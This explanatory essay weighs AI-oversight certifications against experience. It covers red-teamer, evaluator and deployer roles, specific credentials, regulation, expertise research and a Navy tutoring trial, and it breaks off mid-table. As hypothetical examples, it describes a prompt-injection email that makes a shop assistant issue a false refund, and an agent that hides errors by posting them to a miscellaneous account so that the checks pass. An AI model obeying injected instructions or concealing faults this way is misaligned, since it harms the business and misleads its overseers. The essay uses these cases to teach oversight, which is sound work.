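# Can Certification Produce Competent AI Overseers Faster Than Experience?

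## Who oversees AI systems, and what credentials they can earn

AI oversight is the human work of finding, judging and stopping failures in AI systems. Overseers include security specialists who attack a system before criminals do, testers who measure what it can do, and staff who deploy it in an organisation and are responsible for the results. Much of their work now concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little human involvement. Agents have spread faster than people have gained experience of how they fail. Training companies, professional bodies and AI developers have responded with certifications for the people who attack, audit and deploy these systems.

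A certification is a credential in which a third party formally states that a person has met a set standard. It is attractive for AI oversight because it is faster than experience. A course takes days or weeks, while people who learn from incidents (real failures that caused harm or could have) have to wait for them to happen. Most of the evidence on whether certification leads to the same competence comes from older occupations, because AI credentials are too new to have a track record.

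### Three jobs

A red-teamer attacks an AI system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, a shop might have a customer-service assistant that reads incoming email and can issue refunds. The red-teamer sends it an email with a hidden instruction to refund a purchase that never happened, then checks whether it issues the refund. Security people call this attack prompt injection. One lucky success is of little use, so a competent red-teamer finds out which wordings work and why, how much an attacker could take, and whether the obvious fix stops the attack, then documents the work so that an engineer can reproduce it.

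An evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves, then interprets the results. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a company network. The evaluator sets it 50 break-in tasks, and it completes four. The model may lack the skill, or the test machine may have lacked a tool the tasks needed, or the time limit may have cut off promising attempts. One of the four successes may have come from a password that somebody left in a file by mistake. A competent evaluator reads enough of the records to distinguish between these explanations, and says how far the result applies outside the test conditions.

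An agent deployer puts an AI agent to work in an organisation and is responsible for supervising it. In an accounts department, the agent might match invoices to payments. The deployer decides which payments it can make alone, which need a person's approval, what the log must record and who can switch the agent off. The hard part is catching silent defects, which are errors in the agent's work that pass the visible checks. For example, the agent might make the books balance by posting every unexplained difference to a miscellaneous account, which a competent deployer would think to check.

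### Scoring an overseer

All three jobs involve deciding whether something is wrong, so two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, describe a good part of an overseer's skill. For example, an evaluator might read 100 records of an agent's work, 20 of which contain a fault that someone planted so that the scorer knows the right answer. If the evaluator flags 15 of those 20, their hit rate is 75%. If they also flag 8 of the 80 sound records, their false alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed because someone who flagged all 100 records would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing the faulty records from the sound ones. If a course raised the evaluator's hits from 15 to 18 but their false alarms from 8 to 30, it would mainly have taught them to flag more records.

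False alarms matter more when failures are rare, as they usually are at work. If the same evaluator checked 10,000 records, of which only 10 were faulty, then at the same rates they would catch seven or eight of the faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. People who work through such a queue tend to stop reading carefully. An exam in which one item in five is faulty would not reveal this problem.

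Researchers compare groups of people using the effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores within the groups). If trained people find 14 of 20 planted faults on average, untrained people find 12, and the standard deviation is 4, the effect size is (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then does better than about 69% of untrained people. Because the effect size has no units, researchers can use it to compare results from a test of airport screeners with results from a test of electronics technicians. However, it doesn't show how well either group performed in absolute terms. In this example, the trained group still misses six of the 20 faults on average, which might be far too many.

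### Training, exam and certificate

A credential combines training that may produce skill, an exam that may measure it, and a certificate that signals it to people who did not see the exam, such as employers, clients and regulators. A person can take a course and skip the exam, or pass an exam because of earlier work experience without taking the course. An employer who sees the certificate cannot tell which of these happened.

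If certified overseers outperform uncertified ones, there are at least three possible explanations: the course taught them something, the exam kept out weaker candidates, or the people who paid to enter were already capable and ambitious. Only the first means that certification produces competent overseers. An exam that only sorts people still helps employers choose among applicants, but it doesn't increase the number of competent overseers.

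Answering the title question requires knowing whether certification produces skill at all, and whether it does so sooner than work experience. Suppose a 40-hour course and a year on the job, about 1,800 hours, each raise performance by an effect size of 0.5. The course is then 45 times as fast per hour. But if the year raises performance by 1.5, and a second and third course add nothing, the course is faster at the start but cannot replace the year. Which of these matters depends on how skilled the overseer has to be, and most people who argue for or against certification don't specify that level.

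### Why demand outruns experience

Some of the demand comes from law. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the marked-up text of the Act in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority" outside personal life, which usually means an organisation. Article 26 specifies no certificate, exam or number of hours, so each employer has to work out what competence means and how to demonstrate it.

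Employers now have longer to do so, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that their start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cobalt, the new date covers systems used in areas including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028. Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines.

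The same amendment weakened the broader duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change because, according to its recitals, strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. An employer can therefore meet Article 4 by running a course, even if one employee learns nothing from it. The legal pressure to show that a particular person is competent comes from the high-risk rules, which have not started to apply.

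In the United States, pressure for AI oversight has come from the developers of the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of one such developer, Anthropic, sets out five principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them in turn. The second is testing and auditing by outsiders, and the third is evaluators inside the labs with "employee-like access". Congress has passed little so far, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

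Other plans have shorter deadlines. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluation regime for advanced AI. Audits and evaluations need staff. AI agents are only a few years old, so nobody has ten years' experience of supervising them, and an employer who must fill a post by a fixed date cannot wait for candidates to work through a few incidents first.

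### The credentials on sale

Five credentials show the range available to AI overseers. Red-teamers can take OffSec's *AI-300*, a course that leads to the OSAI+ certification, or earn EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*. Both companies sell security training. *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, describes the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) exam, which evaluators with a background in auditing can take. People who design and deploy agents can take the exam for Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect* credential or Microsoft's exam for "agentic AI business solutions architects".

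| Credential | Nearest role | Exam | What the candidate must bring | Listed price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffSec, OSAI+ | Red-teamer | Practical, 24 hours | No formal requirement listed; designed for experienced security professionals | From $1,749 |
| EC-Council, COASP | Red-teamer | 70 questions, 6 hours | Two years' security work, or the official course | Course from $1,699 |
| ISACA, AAIA | Evaluator | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2.5 hours | An active audit or accountancy qualification | $50 to apply, on top of the exam fee |
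| Anthropic, Claude Certified Architect | Agent deployer | 60 multiple-choice questions | Earlier courses, and solutions already built with the company's tools | $99 |
| Microsoft, Agentic AI Business Solutions Architect | Agent deployer | 100 minutes | At least one earlier Microsoft certification | Varies by country |

OSAI+ comes closest to testing the job itself. The course has 50 to 100 hours of content, or roughly one to three working weeks. OffSec's exam guide describes a practical, proctored exam in which candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network of ten machines. They then have another 24 hours to upload a report detailed enough for a technically competent reader to repeat every step. Eight machines carry points, and the pass mark is 75 out of 100. The published point values imply that five of these eight have an AI-focused weakness and are worth exactly 75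 points in total, while conventional targets are worth the other 25. Passing requires at least four of the five AI-focused machines, so a good conventional hacker who knows nothing about AI cannot pass.

The exam treats the two rates above unequally. It rewards hits, but the guide lists no penalty beyond lost time for wasting effort on the two remaining machines, which have no weakness and are included for realism. Candidates also know that the network has weaknesses, while a red-teamer at work doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking.

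OffSec also encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who refuse will probably find the exam extremely hard. A pass therefore shows what a person and an AI model can do together. This fairly reflects how the job is done now, but an employer cannot tell how much of the skill belongs to the person, or how well that person would do on a target that the model handles badly.

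By number of questions, COASP is mostly a knowledge exam, although EC-Council calls it "hands-on". Phoenix TS's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, a training provider's page for the course, lists 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 performance-based ones. EC-Council tries out the questions on a sample group under a committee of subject experts, then sets a pass mark between 60% and 85% for each version of the exam. This is sensible practice and makes one version about as hard as another, but it does not show that people who pass find more weaknesses at work than people who fail.

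The AAIA exam tests only knowledge. AI operations account for 46% of the exam, governance and risk for 33%, and auditing tools and techniques for 21%, according to ISACA's candidate guide (2025). At 100 seconds a question, the exam can show whether a candidate knows what an audit of an AI system should cover, but hardly whether they would have noticed the password in the file. Holders must then complete ten hours of continuing education on AI every year (ISACA, *How to get AAIA certified*), which is modest for a syllabus that may age quickly.

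Unlike OffSec's exam, Anthropic's exam for agent deployers doesn't allow AI help. *Official Exam Details*, a third-party guide despite its name, describes a closed-book test in which each question presents a working system and the candidate answers as its architect. The pass mark is 720 out of 1,000. *Lessons from the Anthropic Architect exam*, written by a candidate who took it, reports that most of the syllabus concerns fixed checks around the model, with a human taking over when a check fails. This is relevant because deciding when a person must step in is a large part of a deployer's work. But choosing the right design from four options doesn't show that a candidate would notice when an agent starts posting differences to the miscellaneous account. Microsoft does include monitoring agents and reading their operating data among the skills it expects. Its certification, like Anthropic's,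 lasts a year, and holders renew it through a free online assessment, according to Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam AB-100*.

All five credentials presuppose some form of experience. OffSec aims its course at working penetration testers, red-teamers and security engineers. EC-Council warns on its course page that COASP "is not a beginner course". ISACA describes AAIA as "designed for experienced auditors", and the qualifications required for it usually take years of study and supervised work. Anthropic expects candidates to have already built things with its tools, and the third-party guide puts the recommended amount of experience at six months or more. Microsoft describes its candidate as "an accomplished solution architect", and the training firm Lumify Work lists the associate-level certifications, one of which the candidate must already hold.

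A penetration tester who passes OSAI+ after 80 hours of study has also relied on several years of earlier experience. The course may be an excellent way to apply existing skills to AI systems, which would be valuable because security professionals and auditors far outnumber people with experience of AI failures. But the tester's success is not evidence that a newcomer could reach the same level in 80 hours. COASP's entry rule comes closest to equating training with experience, since candidates need either two years of security work or the official course, which Phoenix TS teaches in five days. EC-Council presents this as a condition for sitting the exam and does not claim that the course teaches as much as two years of work.

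None of the five issuers' certification pages gives evidence that passing predicts performance at work, or even reports how holders perform. For the red-teaming credentials, there has been little time to collect such evidence. EC-Council says it launched the COASP programme on 15 March 2026, and the earliest exam slot that OffSec opened for OSAI+ was 15 July 2026, so the oldest OSAI+ certificates were about four months old in early December. It would not be hard for an issuer to give holders and non-holders with the same number of years of work experience the same AI systems to check, some with planted faults and some without, and compare their hit rates and false alarm rates. Until somebody does this, the record of older IT certifications is the nearest substitute.

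### Britain's plan for a profession

Employers choosing among these credentials have little information beyond the issuers' own descriptions. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) discusses this problem in AI assurance, the British term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, which includes much of what evaluators do. An estimated 12,500 people work in the sector in the UK. The government found that certifications for them already existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use.

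The roadmap compared three ways to raise quality. The first is to certify or register individuals, which it calls professionalisation. The second is to certify processes. A firm would earn a quality mark for a method, such as how it tests a model's performance or audits it for bias, whoever carries out the work. The third is to accredit whole firms, with UKAS checking that they are competent, impartial and consistent.

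The roadmap put certifying individuals ahead of certifying processes or accrediting firms, largely because the alternatives were not ready. Both depend on technical standards, and those for AI are few, new and little used. Certifying a method too early could also suggest a consensus that does not exist, and would make it harder for firms to change the method as practice improves. Cost was another concern. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the price kept many firms out. Accrediting firms was also difficult because providers offer such different services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

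Certifying people has difficulties too, as the government acknowledges in the roadmap. It needs courses and qualifications that mostly do not exist yet, the boundaries with data science, cybersecurity and privacy are unclear, and an immediate move to a regulated profession "may be premature". ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), a summary from the chartered accountants' institute, identifies the same gaps. The benefits the government lists come mainly from signalling. Firms could show clients that they employ qualified staff, and newcomers could trust that a course would help their careers. The government offers no evidence that certified assurers find more faults. That is understandable in a plan for a young market, but it means the case for certifying individuals first was based on feasibility.

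The roadmap also distinguishes professional certification from professional registration, which people often confuse. In its usage, certification gives someone the opportunity to develop knowledge in a subject, while registration assesses the skills, knowledge *and experience* a person already has against a standard, as happens for teachers and dentists. A register could therefore take past work into account in a way that an exam cannot.

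The government promised a consortium and launched it in June 2026, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. By late 2026 the consortium had a chair, Emma McGuigan, and founding members that included UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It had also divided its work into five streams: skills; ethics and registration; access to information; data standards; and building the profession. At that point it had mostly produced a programme of work. Its first-year outputs, including a skills and competencies framework and a voluntary code of ethics, are due around mid-2027.

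A certification scheme would come after those. techUK, the trade body that leads the consortium's industry group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the likely starting point is AI auditing, the most mature part of the market. For now, techUK says, auditors and evaluators are largely piecing the profession together themselves. The fifth stream has yet to settle whether Britain will certify or register these people, and so how much their experience will count.

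## What research on expertise predicts

How much an overseer's experience should count depends on what people learn from experience, which psychologists explain in two well-known ways. According to the first account, which began with fire commanders, people learn to recognise situations through years of real cases, and rules cannot replace that skill. In the second, which began with musicians, people stop improving once they can do their job adequately, unless they practise in a particular way. Both accounts predate AI oversight, so their implications for it are predictions.

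### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is based on interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described incidents that had tested them, and the researchers identified 156 points in 32 incidents where the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works, without feeling that they were deciding anything. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points. The researchers had expected them to compare two options at a time, because there was no time for more.

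Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It has five steps, which a fire at a plastics factory illustrates:

1. The commander notices cues. Smoke was coming out of the front of the factory.
2. He recognises a type of situation that he has met many times. This looked like a simple fire.
3. He knows what to expect from that type. If the water was reaching the source of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds.
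4. He also knows what usually works, so a workable action is the first to come to mind. He aimed the hoses at the source of the smoke.
5. If he has doubts, he imagines carrying out the action. He then goes ahead, adjusts the plan, or drops it and considers the next most typical action.

The smoke did not turn white, so the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. For AI oversight, this third step may matter more than the fourth, which Gary Klein's website treats as the model's most critical claim. A person who knows what to expect can notice that something is missing. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and hosed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire had been in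 the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect did not fit the usual pattern. Someone experienced in deploying an AI agent might feel the same unease when the accounts balance at the first attempt, if the agent usually raises a dozen queries.

Imagining an action shows whether it is likely to work, but not whether it is the best one available. One commander had to rescue a woman who was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He rejected a harness because turning her to fit it would have endangered her and his crew, and he rejected a strap for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, then chose a ladder belt, all in under a minute. Ladder belts are sized for firefighters in heavy coats, so the woman slipped through it, and luckily a crew below caught her.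 He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

Under this model, experience has the advantage because the first two steps rely on cues that are hard to put into words. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is useless to someone who cannot tell when a roof is about to collapse. At the plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, but the commander had walked on enough roofs to know the difference, and he ordered the crew off.

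The researchers in the 1988 study relied on officers' memories, interviewed nobody with less than 12 years' experience, and did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. They presented their model as a hypothesis. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that others have since replicated it in fields such as military command and the management of offshore oil installations. The description of how experienced people decide is therefore fairly secure, but it doesn't show how much better they decide than people with a few weeks of good training.

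### Whether the cases must be real

The model also does not specify whether people must experience cases firsthand to learn from them. Kahneman and Klein write that the commanders drew on "both real and virtual experience" and had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought. The 1988 study recommended that training focus on fine perceptual distinctions and a wide range of experiences, and questioned the value of teaching people a method of comparing options that they would have no time to use.

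Some of what nurses learn from experience has been turned into a course. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Kahneman and Klein recount that researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme for new nurses around them. The programme spread widely, although Kahneman and Klein don't report how well its graduates detect infections.

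If training based on experienced nurses' cues works, new nurses benefit from cases they never saw, but other nurses had to see those cases first. This is harder to do for AI credentials because few people have watched enough agents fail for researchers to learn the cues from them, which leaves course writers with less to teach. Course writers may be able to make agents fail on purpose and study those failures, which nobody could do with illness in babies.

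Long experience also doesn't help if it contains the wrong cases. The fire study includes a blaze at an oil pumping station, where a ruptured tank sent up flames more than 50 feet high. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it and were, Klein and colleagues write, "reduced to the level of novices". They tried things for two days, spent the third planning, and needed seven days to contain the fire. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. An employer who asks for ten years in cybersecurity may likewise hire someone whose experience doesn't include the kinds of cases the job involves.

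### Practice aimed at a weakness

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) argues instead that differences in skill, even among elite performers, closely follow the amount of deliberate practice each person has done. Deliberate practice means effortful activities designed to improve performance. In the standard form, a teacher identifies a weakness and sets a task that isolates it, and the student repeats the task with immediate feedback. The model was the music academy, where master teachers give individual instruction and draw on centuries of knowledge about what works (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019, *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*).

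Suppose an evaluator tends to miss cases where an AI succeeded by using a leaked password. A trainer could give them 30 short records that target this weakness, tell them after each one whether they were right, and make the leaks harder to spot as the evaluator improves. At work, the evaluator might see two such records in a month, and probably nobody would tell them if they missed one.

Time on the job should therefore add little after an initial period. Ericsson later proposed, in a handbook chapter, that just doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement, and that to improve, people must deliberately try to change particular aspects of their performance. Employers pay workers to finish tasks, and workers usually do this in the way that already works. The difficult part of a job may also come up too rarely for anyone to get better at it.

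This is encouraging for training, since a trainer can fit more hard cases into a week than a job may offer in a year, and can supply the answers. Medical schools have moved partly in this direction. *Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning* (McGaghie et al., 2021) credits Ericsson's ideas with moving medical education away from "dated apprenticeship training".

### How much practice explains

The evidence that deliberate practice matters in professional work is much weaker than the evidence from games or music. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 157 effect sizes from more than 11,000 people. In games, differences in how much people practiced were associated with 26% of the variance in their performance. The figure was 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than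 1% in professions. Across all fields it was about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

These percentages are squared correlations, and their square roots are easier to interpret. For games the correlation is √0.26, or about 0.51, so we would expect a player whose practice is one standard deviation above average to perform about half a standard deviation above average. For professions the correlation is below 0.1, so the same amount of extra practice predicts an advantage of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which an employer would hardly notice.

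Practice could still make a substantial difference to a professional's skill despite this finding. If 100 evaluators all took the same 40-hour course, hours of practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if the course had doubled everyone's hit rate. Performance is also harder to measure in most professions than in chess, where players have ratings based on wins and losses, and poor measurement lowers a correlation. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara et al., 2016) acknowledges that measurement error accounts for some of the unexplained variance. It cites a reanalysis of chess and music in which deliberate practice accounted for about a third of the variance that researchers could measure reliably, which is more than the meta-analysis found but leaves about two thirds to other factors.

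Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis had mostly measured something other than deliberate practice. His most detailed criticism concerns the 2016 review of sports, which used the same procedure. Ericsson (2016) argued that the review combined different kinds of practice, and that 9 of its 52 effect sizes were not pure estimates of practice. The review also left out two estimates for individual training led by a coach, which is the closest thing in sport to a music lesson. Their correlations with performance were 0.87 and 0.92.

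Those two figures are probably too high. They come from comparing international athletes with national ones, and comparing groups chosen for their different levels tends to inflate a correlation. Ericsson's statistics for the first estimate also imply a sample of only about 30 athletes. But he is right that an hour with a coach and an hour of ordinary training may have very different effects, and a review that adds them together cannot show this. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether the theory is testable. If its defenders can exclude any practice that fails to predict performance, no result could count against it.

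Neither side's position gives much support to certification. If practice is defined broadly, the amount of it barely predicts who performs well in a profession. Under Ericsson's narrower definition, practice is very effective, but a course that takes everyone through the same modules doesn't qualify, however hands-on it is. Individual tutoring would come closer to meeting that definition, so a US Navy trial that compared sixteen weeks of tutoring with nine years of service is especially relevant.

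### When people learn from experience

Both theories require a person to find out whether they were right. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein studied experts' successes. They worked together for several years on when to trust professional intuition, and agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

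A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as regular because a good player reliably makes better bets, although any one bet can lose. Long-term political forecasting does not count as regular. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Neither experience nor a course helps if the environment has no cues to learn.

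The same person can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Their example is auditors, who may be skilled at judging hard data such as accounts receivable but do much less well with signs of fraud. Auditors are the people ISACA's AI credential admits, and many silent defects are more like fraud than like arithmetic mistakes, because nothing looks wrong on the surface.

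People are also poor at telling which of their intuitions to trust. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. An employer therefore learns little from an overseer's confidence, and more from asking how the overseer learned of their mistakes.

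Feedback can also be plentiful but wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) recounts Hogarth's best-known example, an early 20th-century New York doctor famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid and was always right, because he carried the infection between patients on his hands.

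Their paper defines the two kinds more exactly by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The information can differ because some evidence never reaches the learner, because the cases change without the learner noticing, or because the learner's own actions affect the results, as the doctor's did.

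All three can happen to a deployer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 reconciliations, of which 5 contain a visible error and another 20 contain a silent defect that nobody finds. The deployer sees 5 errors and concludes the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 2.5%. After 10,000 reconciliations, the estimate is just as wrong, but the deployer is more confident in it. The supplier may then change the model, so the old error rate no longer applies. And if the deployer gives the agent only easy invoices, it will look reliable even if it can't handle difficult ones.

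### Feedback in the three jobs

The table below applies these conditions to each role. The entries are judgements based on what the jobs involve, not measurements.

| Role | How regular the cues are | How soon feedback comes | How often failures occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teamer | Fairly regular within one system, less so across systems | Minutes for an attack that works; often never for a weakness missed | Often, because the red-teamer provokes them |
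| Evaluator | Regular for faults in the test, such as a missing tool; weak for behaviour outside it | Hours or days if someone reruns the test; months or never for behaviour after release | Test faults are common; serious failures after release are rare |
| Agent deployer | Regular for visible errors; uncertain for silent defects | Minutes for a rejected payment; months or never for a silent defect | Rare for any one task, and partly hidden |

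Red-teamers seem to get faster feedback than evaluators and deployers, but mainly when an attack succeeds. When the shop assistant refunds a purchase that never happened, the red-teamer knows at once that the attack worked. But when 40 attacks fail, the system may be secure or the red-teamer may have tried the wrong 40, and the red-teamer usually doesn't find out which. Red-teamers can therefore learn quickly which attacks work, but only slowly when it is safe to stop looking. They can also mistake a failed attack for a success. If a model agrees to explain how to do something dangerous but gets it wrong, a red-teamer without the relevant knowledge won't notice the error.

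Evaluators have more feedback than the claim suggests, although they have to create it. If an evaluator suspects that a time limit cut off promising attempts, they can double the limit and see whether the model completes more tasks. They might check 20 such guesses in a week, and so become good at spotting faulty tests. They get much less feedback on whether a test result predicts what the model will do once thousands of people use it, so their expertise, like the auditors', is likely to be fractionated.

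The claim fits deployers best. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment, quoted on David Didau's education blog, is the emergency room, where a doctor sees how patients respond in the short term but often doesn't hear what happens to them later. A deployer likewise sees that a payment went through but may not learn until an audit that it shouldn't have. Checking a random sample of the agent's work by hand would provide some of the missing feedback, but it takes up time the agent was supposed to save. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so deployers may make less use of whatever feedback they do get.

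Training should therefore have its greatest advantage over experience where work provides the poorest feedback but a trainer knows the right answers. Silent defects fit this description because they can go unnoticed at work, but a trainer can plant them. In related experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another before judging probabilities judged quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. Experience should do relatively better for finding attacks that work, because red-teamers already get quick feedback from a real system on the job.

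A course can also be a wicked environment if its cases differ from those at work. For example, a trainee who gets used to finding a fault in every fifth record may keep raising alarms at that rate on the job.

### When the model changes

The system that overseers learned about may also be replaced, a problem firefighters mostly don't have. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment with the card game bridge that suggests what could happen. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play against a computer under changed rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, while others altered its deep structure, or how it is played. The perceptual changes caused more trouble for novices, and the structural ones caused more trouble for experts. One explanation is that the experts' habits had become automatic and got in the way of new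 ones. The experts still beat the novices at the modified game, but with a smaller advantage than before.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. They instead tested for inflexibility within chess, using problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Strong players often fixed on the familiar solution, and its presence lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, but the best players were the least prone to this. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, also argues that experts can avoid becoming inflexible, depending on their task environment and where they direct their attention.

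Changing rules are a large part of the problem in AI oversight. Suppose a deployer has spent a year with an agent that sometimes invented invoice numbers, and has learned to spot them quickly. The supplier then replaces the model. If the new one still invents invoice numbers but writes its reports in a different style, the change is perceptual, and an experienced deployer should adapt more easily than a beginner. But the new model may instead invent nothing and post unexplained differences to the miscellaneous account. A deployer who checks invoice numbers will then find no errors and may conclude that the new agent is safer.

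Recently certified overseers have the same problem if their course used the old model. They have had less time to form habits, but they also know less about accounts, suppliers and other things that don't change with the model. The bridge result suggests that experienced overseers would lose more when a new model fails in new ways, but still do better than newcomers. An employer could test this by giving both groups the same planted faults before and after a change of model. If the experienced group fell behind after the change, the employer would have a reason to retrain everyone whenever the model changes.

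## Navy technicians: sixteen weeks of tutoring against nine years of service

In spring 2012, Navy recruits who had spent 16 weeks learning to run computer networks competed against sailors who had done the job for more than nine years on average. The recruits had learned from the Digital Tutor, a program built for DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. They fixed twice as many faults as the sailors, which is the most direct evidence that newly trained people can outperform experienced ones in technical work. The sailors did better in only one exercise, finding security problems that nobody had reported, which is also the exercise most like AI oversight.

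The Navy wanted faster training because experienced technicians were scarce. About 2,000 new sailors trained as information systems technicians each year, but ships still referred about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore. DARPA aimed to give recruits the skill of an experienced technician in the 16 weeks the Navy already allowed for basic technical training.

### How the Digital Tutor worked

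*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the developers based the program on how human tutors teach. Fletcher and Morrison worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that evaluated the tutor independently of its developer. The developers first interviewed technicians known for their expertise to find out which problems and insights had made them good. They then recruited 24 specialists, each for one part of the subject, after watching each of them teach a student for half an hour. In 2009 these specialists taught a small class of sailors, mostly one-to-one, for 15 weeks of a 16-week course, and the developers recorded the sessions. For each topic, a specialist and an engineer turned the recordings into software, tested it on students and revised it until it worked.

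Students practised on the same systems that ships used, while the program followed what they did. A typical lesson went like this:

1. The program explained a concept and set a realistic problem that required it.
2. It tracked the student's actions on the live system and inferred what they understood.
3. It asked the student to explain why something had or hadn't worked, even when their answer was right. It rarely gave a direct hint, and if the student made a careless mistake, it let them carry on until they discovered it.
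4. It chose the next problem to correct a misunderstanding, or set a harder one.

If the program could not interpret a student's answer, it called a Navy instructor. Instructors also ran a two-hour study session after each day's six hours of tutoring. Problems progressed from exercises of a few steps to open-ended tasks that took 30 to 40 minutes. Each topic lasted about a week for everyone, so fast students went on to harder problems instead of finishing early.

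The tutoring was close to deliberate practice, but its research and development cost $35.5 million, according to *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014).

### The trial

The final assessment compared three groups of 12. The tutor graduates had no IT experience before their 16 weeks of training. The classroom graduates had just finished a conventional 35-week course. The experienced sailors had served as technicians for 4 to 15 years, averaging 9.6. According to Fletcher and Morrison, these sailors' commands had picked them as especially capable. The three groups had similar scores on the armed forces' general ability test, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the results.

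Troubleshooting was the main exercise. Teams of three spent two and a half days on faults that the examiners had planted in copies of a ship's network. The examiners took these faults from about 20,000 problems that ships had referred to experts on shore. One team's instructions read only, "Lt Sulu complains he is not receiving email." The examiners had added a false route to the mail server, which cut the server off from users' computers, and the solution was to delete the route. Three examiners agreed on a score from 0 to 5 for each problem.

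The table gives Fletcher and Morrison's results for the tutor graduates and the experienced sailors. A positive effect size means the tutor graduates did better.

| Measure | Tutor graduates | Experienced sailors | Effect size | Scores behind each average |
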